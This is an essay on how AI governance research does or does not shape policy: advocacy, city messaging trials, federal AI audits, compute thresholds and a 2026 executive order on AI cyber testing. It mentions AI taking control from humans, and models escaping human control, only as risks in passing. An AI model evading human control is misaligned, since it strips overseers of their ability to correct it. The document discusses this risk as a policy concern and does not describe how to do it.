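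### Arguments against more advocacy

Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, takes the possibility of superintelligent AI fairly seriously, but he thinks that pressure to act produces bad rules that are hard to remove. He also considers the US government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer.

Segerie replies that the disagreement comes down to how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance that AI takes control from humans is close to even, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a clumsy law. Green-Lowe makes a similar argument with numbers. He estimates that his group's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. If they lowered the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and each life is worth $1 million, the benefit would be $1 trillion.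 The result depends on the 0.1, for which he has no direct evidence. Someone who thought the same rules would concentrate power in a few companies could conclude that they would make a disaster more likely.

Recent AI rules have also been easier to undo than Ball's argument suggests. President Biden's executive order lasted only 15 months, and the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply. A federal statute would probably last longer.

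Advocacy could also turn AI safety into a partisan cause, so that one party rejects it because the other supports it. Green-Lowe thinks four hours of training is enough to teach most advocates to avoid partisan language, and recommends supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties. Segerie answers that AI policy is already partisan, but his own figures suggest otherwise, at least for extreme risks. By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed those risks, so advocates have bipartisan interest to lose.

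A failed campaign might also do damage. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has argued that when even California does not enact a fairly modest safety bill, as happened with SB 1047, lawmakers elsewhere may conclude the case for such laws is weak. Green-Lowe replies that waiting does not avoid the fight, because companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, and that advocates get better only with practice.

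Researchers also have a more personal reason for caution, since they may lose access to officials if they become known as campaigners. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the options to a preferred policy, and an "honest broker", who uses it to widen them. An official who wants an honest broker may stop inviting someone who behaves like an issue advocate. Segerie accepts this, saying that international institutions invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious organization, and that pure advocacy groups can achieve only so much. He proposes that some organizations press from outside while others advise from within.

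Staying welcome can also mean leaving out specific concerns. About ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk in it because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the rest. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie does not say which had more effect.

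Experiments suggest that advocacy harms scientists' credibility less than many of them fear, but that the harm depends on what they advocate. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of several versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. In it, he reported a finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed several solutions, called for action in general or urged one specific policy. Readers found him about as credible when he called for limits on carbon emissions as when he only reported a finding, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants.

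Taking sides in an election appears to be riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some participants in a survey of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to seek its information on COVID-19, while learning of the endorsement made little difference to Biden supporters.

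For AI researchers, supporting a specific safety rule is closer to the first experiment, and funding or endorsing candidates is closer to the second. But both experiments tested members of the public. A minister's adviser who decides whom to invite may care more about discretion than credibility, and neither experiment measured that.

### Where this view and the missing-link view part ways

The two views overlap, since an advocate who meets an official also links that official to the research. They differ on what happens after the official understands the research and trusts the person who brought it.

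Suppose the same broker takes two equally sound findings to the same official, and acting on one of them would cost a powerful company a great deal. On the missing-link view, both should have a good chance of being acted on, but if interests decide, the costly one should usually fail. Wyoming's education department could copy a template on AI in schools because nobody stood to lose much, whereas DNA screening remained voluntary long after officials had heard the case for it. However, these two examples differ in many other ways.

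If politics decides, we would also expect officials to start or stop using research when power changes hands, even if the evidence hasn't changed. The endangerment finding fits this prediction well, as does the US health department's 2026 decision to stop using disparate impact, which weakened its ban on discriminatory algorithms.

The views also disagree about the value of repetition. A second or third group with the same message adds little if officials merely lack information, but it matters a lot if they need to know that a position has support. Donors who refuse to fund an organization because another already covers the same subject assume that the problem is a lack of information.

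Some evidence counts against the simplest form of the political view. The EPA issued the endangerment finding despite strong industry opposition, and the AI Act contains duties that Google, Microsoft and Meta tried to remove. Ball has also suggested that many officials outside the United States have heard the arguments about human-level AI and dismiss them as an American preoccupation. If he is right, better links or more advocates of the same kind would not persuade them. Segerie himself concludes that the message needs to come from people with no ties to American AI companies.

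Researchers could test this view directly by comparing how many AI proposals became policy with and without organized opposition, using only proposals that officials had certainly received and understood. Consultation records and lobbying registers contain the raw data, but nobody appears to have made the comparison.

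## The view that governments cannot absorb what they are given

Research can go unused even when nobody opposes it. Officials may ask for a study, help design it and welcome the result, yet their organization may change nothing because nobody is responsible for acting on it. In the closest study of this problem, *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 experiments that American city departments had helped to run.

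### What cities did with their own experiments

Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral science to public services, helped 67 departments in 30 cities test changes to their letters, emails and text messages. In one trial, a city randomly assigned people who owed traffic fines to receive either its usual letter or a simpler one, then counted how many paid within three months. Across all the trials, the new messages raised the response rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 percent.

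Few settings offer better conditions for using evidence. The findings came from the city's own residents, the changes were cheap, and the city's lawyers and communications staff had cleared the wording in advance. Each department got a presentation and a short report in plain language.

Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department what it had sent since its trial. Departments had adopted a tested change in 20 of the 73 trials. The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict the results. A policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compares the predictions with the outcomes.

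| Trials | Experts' average prediction | Actually adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Effect zero or negative (16) | 11% | 25% |
| Effect positive but not statistically significant (24) | 23% | 25% |
| Effect positive and significant (33) | 47% | 30% |
| Altered an existing message (21) | 41% | 67% |
| Created a new message (52) | 30% | 12% |

The experts came close on the overall rate but wrongly expected departments to respond to the strength of the evidence. Departments were almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Whether a department had been sending some version of the message before the trial mattered far more.

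DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organizational inertia. A department has to decide whether to send anything, and then what to say. If it already mails a yearly notice about business taxes, it has the addresses, the budget and staff to mail it, so the wording is easy to change. A message invented for a trial has none of these once the trial ends. Whenever a department failed to adopt a new message, it sent nothing. Two of the abandoned messages had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points.

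Evidence did seem to matter when departments were already sending a message. In the 21 trials that altered an existing message, departments adopted 9 of the 10 changes that had a significant effect and 5 of the 11 that did not, though the sample is small.

The researchers also estimated how much officials learned from a trial. In their model, officials take a weighted average of their earlier beliefs and the trial's result. The weight on the trial is *v*/(*v* + *s*), where *v* is the variance of the officials' earlier beliefs and *s* is the variance of the trial's estimate, so a more precise trial should count for more. For the median trial the weight was 0.13, so officials behaved as if their earlier beliefs counted for 87 percent. A version of the model in which officials completely ignored the results fit the data even better.

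Other explanations for the gap between old and new messages fit the data less well. If postage were the obstacle, the gap should be smaller for emails, but it was about the same. If the gap arose because some cities were better run, it should shrink among trials within the same city, but it did not. That comparison depends on 36 trials in 10 cities, though, and nobody assigned messages at random to be old or new, so some unmeasured difference between them could still explain part of the gap.

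These results do not fit the usual idea of absorptive capacity very well. Larger cities adopted 32 percent of the changes and smaller ones 22 percent. Cities that an outside program had certified as "data-driven" did only slightly better than the rest. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, and all the cities had chosen to run experiments, so the sample leaves out governments with no interest in evidence. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages, they ranked having their leaders make it a priority first, extra staff, training and money lower, and reminders and stronger evidence last.

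### How far letters can stand in for AI rules

The city trials are better evidence of how agencies carry out AI rules than of how legislatures adopt them, because a department has to keep sending a letter, whereas a legislature needs to pass a law only once. The team also left out politics by design, testing only changes that a city could plausibly make. The 27 percent figure therefore cannot be used to predict how many AI proposals will become policy.

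The trials show that research can go unused even when nobody opposes it. Departments dropped 23 of the 33 changes that had clearly worked. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of American foreign aid that suggests the same pattern. Projects that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is what federal agencies did when the law told them to act.

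### Forty-five federal requirements

Writers on AI policy often repeat that US agencies carried out fewer than 40 percent of their legal duties on AI. The figure comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), which was based on a search of public records in October and November 2022. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) attributes it to a study of "Biden-era" practices. Biden was president during the search, but the duties came from two executive orders and a law that President Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020.

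The study checked 45 requirements. Its text says that agencies had implemented 11 of them, though the percentages it gives imply 12, or 27 percent. Agencies had missed the deadline for seven. For the other 26, the researchers could not tell from public documents. "Fewer than 40 percent" is therefore a generous way to describe what they confirmed, but it would be wrong to count all the rest as failures. (A summary table in the paper appears to swap the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented", so anyone who copies it will get 16 percent.)

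One of the duties was to publish a plan for regulating AI. Only five of 41 agencies had done so, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services made a serious attempt, listing 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. Agencies also had to list their own uses of AI in a public inventory. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use machine learning, 23 had published nothing. Customs and Border Protection had disclosed some uses but left out its facial recognition system, for which it had built a public website.

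Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The White House never told agencies which of them had to write a plan, and its guidance on the plans came about 16 months late. Expertise was scarce, since by one estimate fewer than 2 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020. But the researchers infer a lack of capacity from missing documents rather than measuring it. They acknowledge that agencies may also neglect orders they expect a new president to drop. One of the two orders dates from December 2020, a month after Trump lost the election.

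The researchers first released their findings in December 2022, and eight agencies later posted an inventory or an explanation. If the study prompted them, it is an example of AI governance research changing what agencies did, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

### What later audits found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reached a similar view a year later. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

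Agencies did much better under President Biden's 2023 executive order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published the plans that a related memo required. These results somewhat overstate how well agencies did, because GAO chose requirements with clear expectations and some of the plans were late, but the improvement since 2022 is still large.

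It did not take many new people or much money. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, but 89 percent of those publicly named also held another senior post, and only one came from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The rest, excluding the Defense Department, asked for an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officers. Clear deadlines and White House attention probably mattered more, which fits what city officials said about getting priority from their leaders.

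Agencies find it easier to publish a plan than to act on it. Wang and colleagues found that only nine of 42 plans explained how the agency would implement safeguards on generative AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by July 2025 agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations GAO made in 2023. By then President Trump had also revoked Biden's order.

A harder test came on April 3, 2026. A year earlier the White House budget office, OMB, had told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use and a way to appeal, or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results:

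- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, after withdrawing four others.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

Lack of capacity cannot easily explain that last group. Health and Human Services had written the most thorough plan in 2022, and Langevin lists Homeland Security among the agencies with the most developed systems for governing AI. Homeland Security had been through a long government shutdown, but it also uses AI for immigration enforcement and may have had other reasons to keep quiet. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency lacked capacity or was reluctant.

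### What counts as an existing letter in AI policy

If inertia works in AI policy as it did in the cities, researchers should look for documents that officials will produce anyway, such as the AI inventory, and try to change what goes into them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that the inventory has survived since 2020. A 2024 memo added duties to notify people about AI and let them opt out, and the 2025 memo that replaced it dropped both duties but kept the inventory. A researcher who wants agencies to report failures of their AI systems might therefore do better to propose a new field in the inventory than a new report. But inventories also threaten few interests, so anyone who holds the view that politics decides would expect them to survive too.

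Research can also reach government through the contracts agencies routinely sign to buy AI. In July 2025, as part of its campaign against "woke AI", the Trump administration ordered that contracts for language models require "unbiased AI principles". Agencies could make a safety test a condition of sale in the same way. But according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge companies' proposals, and the agencies GAO spoke to did not regularly collect or share what they learned from buying AI.

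Congress passes a defense act every year, which gives AI proposals a regular opening. The 2023 act wrote into law the inventory of federal AI uses that a presidential order had required, and supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to use the same route. Technical standards could also provide an opening once they exist, but missing tools and late drafts have delayed them. Similarly, states that were already writing guidance on AI in schools only had to copy ready-made text. A new agency to license large AI models, by contrast, would need its own staff, budget and procedures before it could use any research.

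GAO's recommendations suggest that having an existing document to change is not enough to get a recommendation adopted. GAO told 15 agencies to correct or complete their inventories, which seems similar to rewording a letter. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of GAO's recommendations, but none of these four was to correct or complete an inventory. The reason may be that a city department sends letters for its own purposes, such as collecting fines, while an agency may see the inventory as paperwork for somebody else. Researchers could test the idea by sorting a large set of AI recommendations by whether they change an existing routine or need a new one, then comparing how often agencies adopt each kind.

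### Lending governments technical staff

Fellowships are a popular remedy for the shortage of expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in the federal government since 1973. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies. A fellow can tell a legislator whether a proposed test is feasible, or help turn a paper into a clause of a bill.

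The programs can report how many fellows they have placed, which bills the fellows worked on and how many stayed in government. These self-reports don't show what the same offices would have done without a fellow. Nobody appears to have compared offices that received an AI fellow with similar offices that did not. A program with more willing hosts than fellows could make this comparison by choosing hosts at random.

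The city trials offer indirect evidence about fellowships. Departments adopted 33 percent of the changes if somebody who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 percent if everyone involved had left. The difference could be due to chance, and it nearly vanished once the researchers allowed for other factors. But it suggests that a fellow's influence may fade after they leave, often after only a year or two. A test that a fellow gets written into a standard contract stays in place, but the benefit of answering colleagues' questions may not last.

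Fellowships can also affect whose research an office absorbs. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leading AI companies, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics could question the legitimacy of the fellows' advice even if it was sound.

### Government AI institutes

A government can also build its own team to test advanced models, so officials do not have to rely on what companies publish. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that started in 2023 with £100 million. In 2025 the institute said it had a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

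The American institute has always been much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release, but it had no legal power to require testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

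Companies made the clearest decisions that followed from either institute's findings. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. This is the company's own account, and it had reason to advertise the partnership, but the account describes a clear case of instrumental use. The case also resembles the successful city trials, because software companies already have staff and procedures for fixing security flaws.

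It is much harder to find a law or regulation that either institute's tests changed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test questions that Scale AI produced with CAISSI, meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale published it only in late October 2026, so agencies have had little time to use it.

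The American institute's position is uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the institute's findings closer to people who can act on them, but it could also make outsiders doubt their independence. If the institute no longer publishes its findings, nobody outside government will be able to check whether a decision followed the evidence.

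## The view that research arrives slowly and by indirect routes

On the fifth view, officials do use AI governance research, but often years later and without remembering where the idea came from. Few laws and rules can be traced to a paper, and many writers infer from this that officials ignore the research. If this view is right, they are mistaken, because a search for the papers behind laws misses most of the research's influence.

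### Knowledge creep

Weiss set out this argument in a 1977 article, *Research for Policy's Sake*, and explained how it might work in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). "Knowledge creep" is the way officials pick up ideas from colleagues, conferences, newspapers and old university courses, until a research finding seems to them like common sense. "Decision accretion" is the way large organizations often reach decisions through small steps rather than at a single moment. It makes little sense to ask which study changed a decision made this way, because by the time a minister signs something, steps such as one office's memo and another's draft budget line have already ruled out most of the options.

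Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas also asked 155 decision-makers in mental health to read summaries of real studies and judge how useful they were. The decision-makers valued sound research with practical recommendations, but also studies that challenged existing policy, even though they could rarely act on those studies at once. This suggests officials want more than instructions from research. But the study recorded only what people said about the summaries, and they may have done little with the research afterwards.

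Weiss recognized that this process can also spread wrong or outdated findings, and called the result "endarkenment".

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) gives an example from nuclear strategy. Over about 15 years, researchers at RAND and affiliated institutions developed concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An arms negotiator could use these ideas every day without citing a RAND paper. The institute says that AI governance has no comparable vocabulary, and proposes a center with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year to develop one. That may understate what already exists, since terms such as "training compute" and "frontier model" have gone from papers into laws within a few years.

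### Research as a way to train advisers

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes two ways to think about the value of research. Under the "product model", a funder pays for written answers to specific questions, as with research on a vaccine. Under the "field building model", the funder also pays for the people involved to become more competent, get to know one another and gain a reputation that makes officials listen to them. Some of these people later advise decision-makers.

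Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written product. He still recommended judging projects mainly by the quality of the research, since weak papers would not produce credible experts. Governments similarly award basic science grants on merit, but justify the spending partly by the skilled people it produces.

Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to anticipate an arms race. But nobody in 1913 could have written a usable plan for 1946, because such a plan depended on relations with the Soviet Union, technical details and the personalities of a few men. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed experts such as Robert Oppenheimer who could apply what they knew to the situation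 at the time. Dafoe therefore thinks that any detailed plan for the international control of AI is almost certain to fail if it is written many years ahead, though writing it may prepare people to make a better one later.

The example also shows the limits of having experts ready, because the effort to control nuclear weapons failed. The 80 percent figure is an uncalculated personal judgment from someone whose organization trained researchers. Dafoe adds in a note that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. Several problems have reached that stage since 2020, including how to test whether a watermark is robust, so written products probably matter more now than they did then.

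### How a measure of computing power became law

Training-compute thresholds are one of the clearest cases of an idea that moved from AI research into law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For a typical language model, researchers estimate it with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

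Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is almost four times a threshold of 10^25 but well under half of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes compute thresholds as a proxy, and discusses the risk that a proxy fails to match what rule-makers care about. For example, better training methods can make a model more dangerous without adding any compute.

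In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown very fast since 2012. Later papers by other researchers linked compute to performance and tracked its growth across many more models. This work gave people a way to describe progress in AI with one number, though none of it proposed a law. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models. It discussed training compute as one way to decide which models to cover, and gave 10^26 operations as an example.

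On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report their plans and safety test results to the government if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order cites no research, as is normal for executive orders. *Frontier AI Regulation* had given the 10^26 figure less than four months earlier, which suggests that the White House took the threshold from the paper or from people who knew it. But the paper had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI's leaders had suggested a compute threshold themselves that May, so officials could have heard the idea from companies. They could also have chosen a round number above every model then known.

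The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no compute threshold. Negotiators agreed on the final terms in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to test it and reduce risks. The preamble describes compute as one relevant approximation of what a model can do, which shows that lawmakers accepted the researchers' reasoning. But the text contains no account of where they learned it, or why they set the threshold ten times lower than the United States had.

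President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, Linklaters interprets this as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. No new study had discredited compute thresholds. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting under the order but never finished it.

State laws still use the executive order's 10^26 threshold, although the order is no longer in force. It appears in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, as it did in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a research organization's political arm, officially sponsored SB 1047, which is better evidence of researchers' involvement than the matching threshold. The later laws could have copied the number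 from earlier bills or the executive order without anyone consulting a paper. Congress could still override these laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

This history supports the view that citation counts miss real influence. Biden's order cites no papers, even though the concept it used came out of AI research. The history gives less support to the claim that research arrives slowly. Policy documents typically cite research about ten years old, but the order came only five years after OpenAI's analysis and a few months after the specific proposal.

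The threshold also illustrates Weiss's worry about what gets lost as research makes its way into policy. Researchers generally recommended compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a paper on the limits of compute thresholds in 2024, after the threshold had already been written into a law and an executive order.

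### From think tank to White House

Ideas can also enter government with the people who wrote about them. The usual example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its researchers, Saif Khan, wrote a series of papers on computer chips. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019), Khan argued that China depended on a few allied countries for the machines that make advanced chips, and that those countries should jointly restrict China's access to them.

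Several people from CSET joined the Biden administration in 2021. Khan worked on technology at the National Security Council, as did CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and Tarun Chhabra, who led the council's technology directorate. Ben Buchanan, who had written a 2020 CSET paper on computing power as one of three drivers of AI, later became a White House adviser on AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

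The papers, the appointments and the rule are all public, but accounts of what happened inside the government are mostly inference. These officials were in a position to influence the rule, and the part on equipment closely resembles what CSET had recommended. The part on chips went further. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a 2020 paper by Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued for keeping China reliant on imported chips, whereas the rule barred China from buying them. If the CSET researchers did shape the policy, they or their colleagues had changed the plan by 2022, much as Dafoe would expect.

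The government might also have acted without them. Before Khan's first papers appeared, the first Trump administration was already pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Officials who wanted such controls may have hired people who agreed with them. In that case, the papers had an effect partly by helping the researchers get hired. Dafoe would still count that as a benefit of funding the research, but the idea for the controls would have come from the government.

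Even when an author joins the government, their ideas may also not become policy. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. When the administration set up a review of advanced AI in 2026, after Ball had left, it chose to review models rather than developers.

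### Safety policies at AI companies

Frontier safety policies are an example of research that reached companies. In such a policy, a company specifies which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it must have before it continues. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. A week later, ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tested AI models, published a general explanation of the idea, which it had already discussed with Anthropic. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

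Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. METR counted 12 companies that had done so by March 2025. California law now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one too.

The link to research is more direct here than for chip controls, because the evaluators promoted the idea openly and worked with the companies that adopted it. Some of those companies' staff had also helped develop it, and research can reach decision-makers very directly when they work at the same company as the researchers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous abilities, had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

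But research alone would not have spread the policies so far. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit, and the Seoul promises put pressure on companies that had none. Companies could also hope that a voluntary policy would make strict laws seem less necessary.

Companies adopted the format more readily than strict safeguards, as SaferAI's low ratings of their risk management suggest. They can also rewrite their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. A study that counted only published policies would therefore overstate what the evaluators achieved.

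### Kingdon's three streams

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, proposes an explanation for when officials pick up research that may have waited for years. It is based on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy.

Kingdon describes three largely independent "streams". In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. In the second, specialists develop and criticize proposals, and the ones that survive tend to be workable, affordable and in line with what politicians value. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and organized interests. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or politics changes. A "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, can then present it as the solution.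 Windows close quickly, so researchers rarely have time to start the research after one opens.

In Kingdon's account, researchers have more influence over which options officials consider than over which problems get attention. So when a paper on licensing AI models goes unused, nobody can tell from the paper alone whether it has failed or might still be used when an opportunity to change policy arises.

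### What officials did after Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos was a chance to see whether officials would use ideas researchers had already prepared. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic withheld it from the public in the spring of 2026. President Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but in May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, a change that Mythos and similar systems had accelerated.

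The first response relied on an existing institution, the Commerce Department's AI institute. On May 5, the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the institute test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements.

An executive order on AI and cybersecurity took longer. President Trump was due to sign a broad version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a new model. The final version allowed up to 30 days, which A&O Shearman's *Trump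 administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation within the administration.

President Trump signed the order on June 2. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the text, which sets up the process in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
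2. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

The order says that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

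Several parts resemble earlier proposals, although the order cites none of them.

| Earlier idea | What the order does |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Adopts it for cyberattacks, on a voluntary basis |
| Identify the most advanced models by training compute | Uses a classified test of cyber ability instead |
| Give defenders early access to powerful models | Adopts it through "trusted partners" |
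| License the developers of advanced models | Says the order does not authorize it |

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had argued in 2025 for giving defenders early access. It looks as if officials picked up this existing research when attention rose, but they could also have taken the idea from Anthropic, which had itself restricted access to Mythos. Testing before release was already a government routine, which made it easy to expand. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order.

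The order took up little research outside cybersecurity. It doesn't require tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or escape human control, although researchers had been writing about both risks for years. Mythos had drawn attention to a particular danger, and officials used the ideas that addressed it. Industry opposition then seems to have weakened the result, as the view that interests decide would predict. Preparation may have affected which tools officials chose, but it did not determine how strong those tools were.

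The order's current status is hard to judge because much of it is secret. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House completed the voluntary framework in early August but showed the details only to participating companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define state of the art. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

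That description reflects a difference between the order and what the government has done. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service says the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. It warns that the voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and notes that the order provides no new money.

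Researchers are still trying to change the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the tests and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal came in October, after officials had finished the framework. If they adopt it in a later revision, it will be a small example of delayed influence, although outsiders won't be able to count it if the adoption is secret.

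### How this view could be proved wrong

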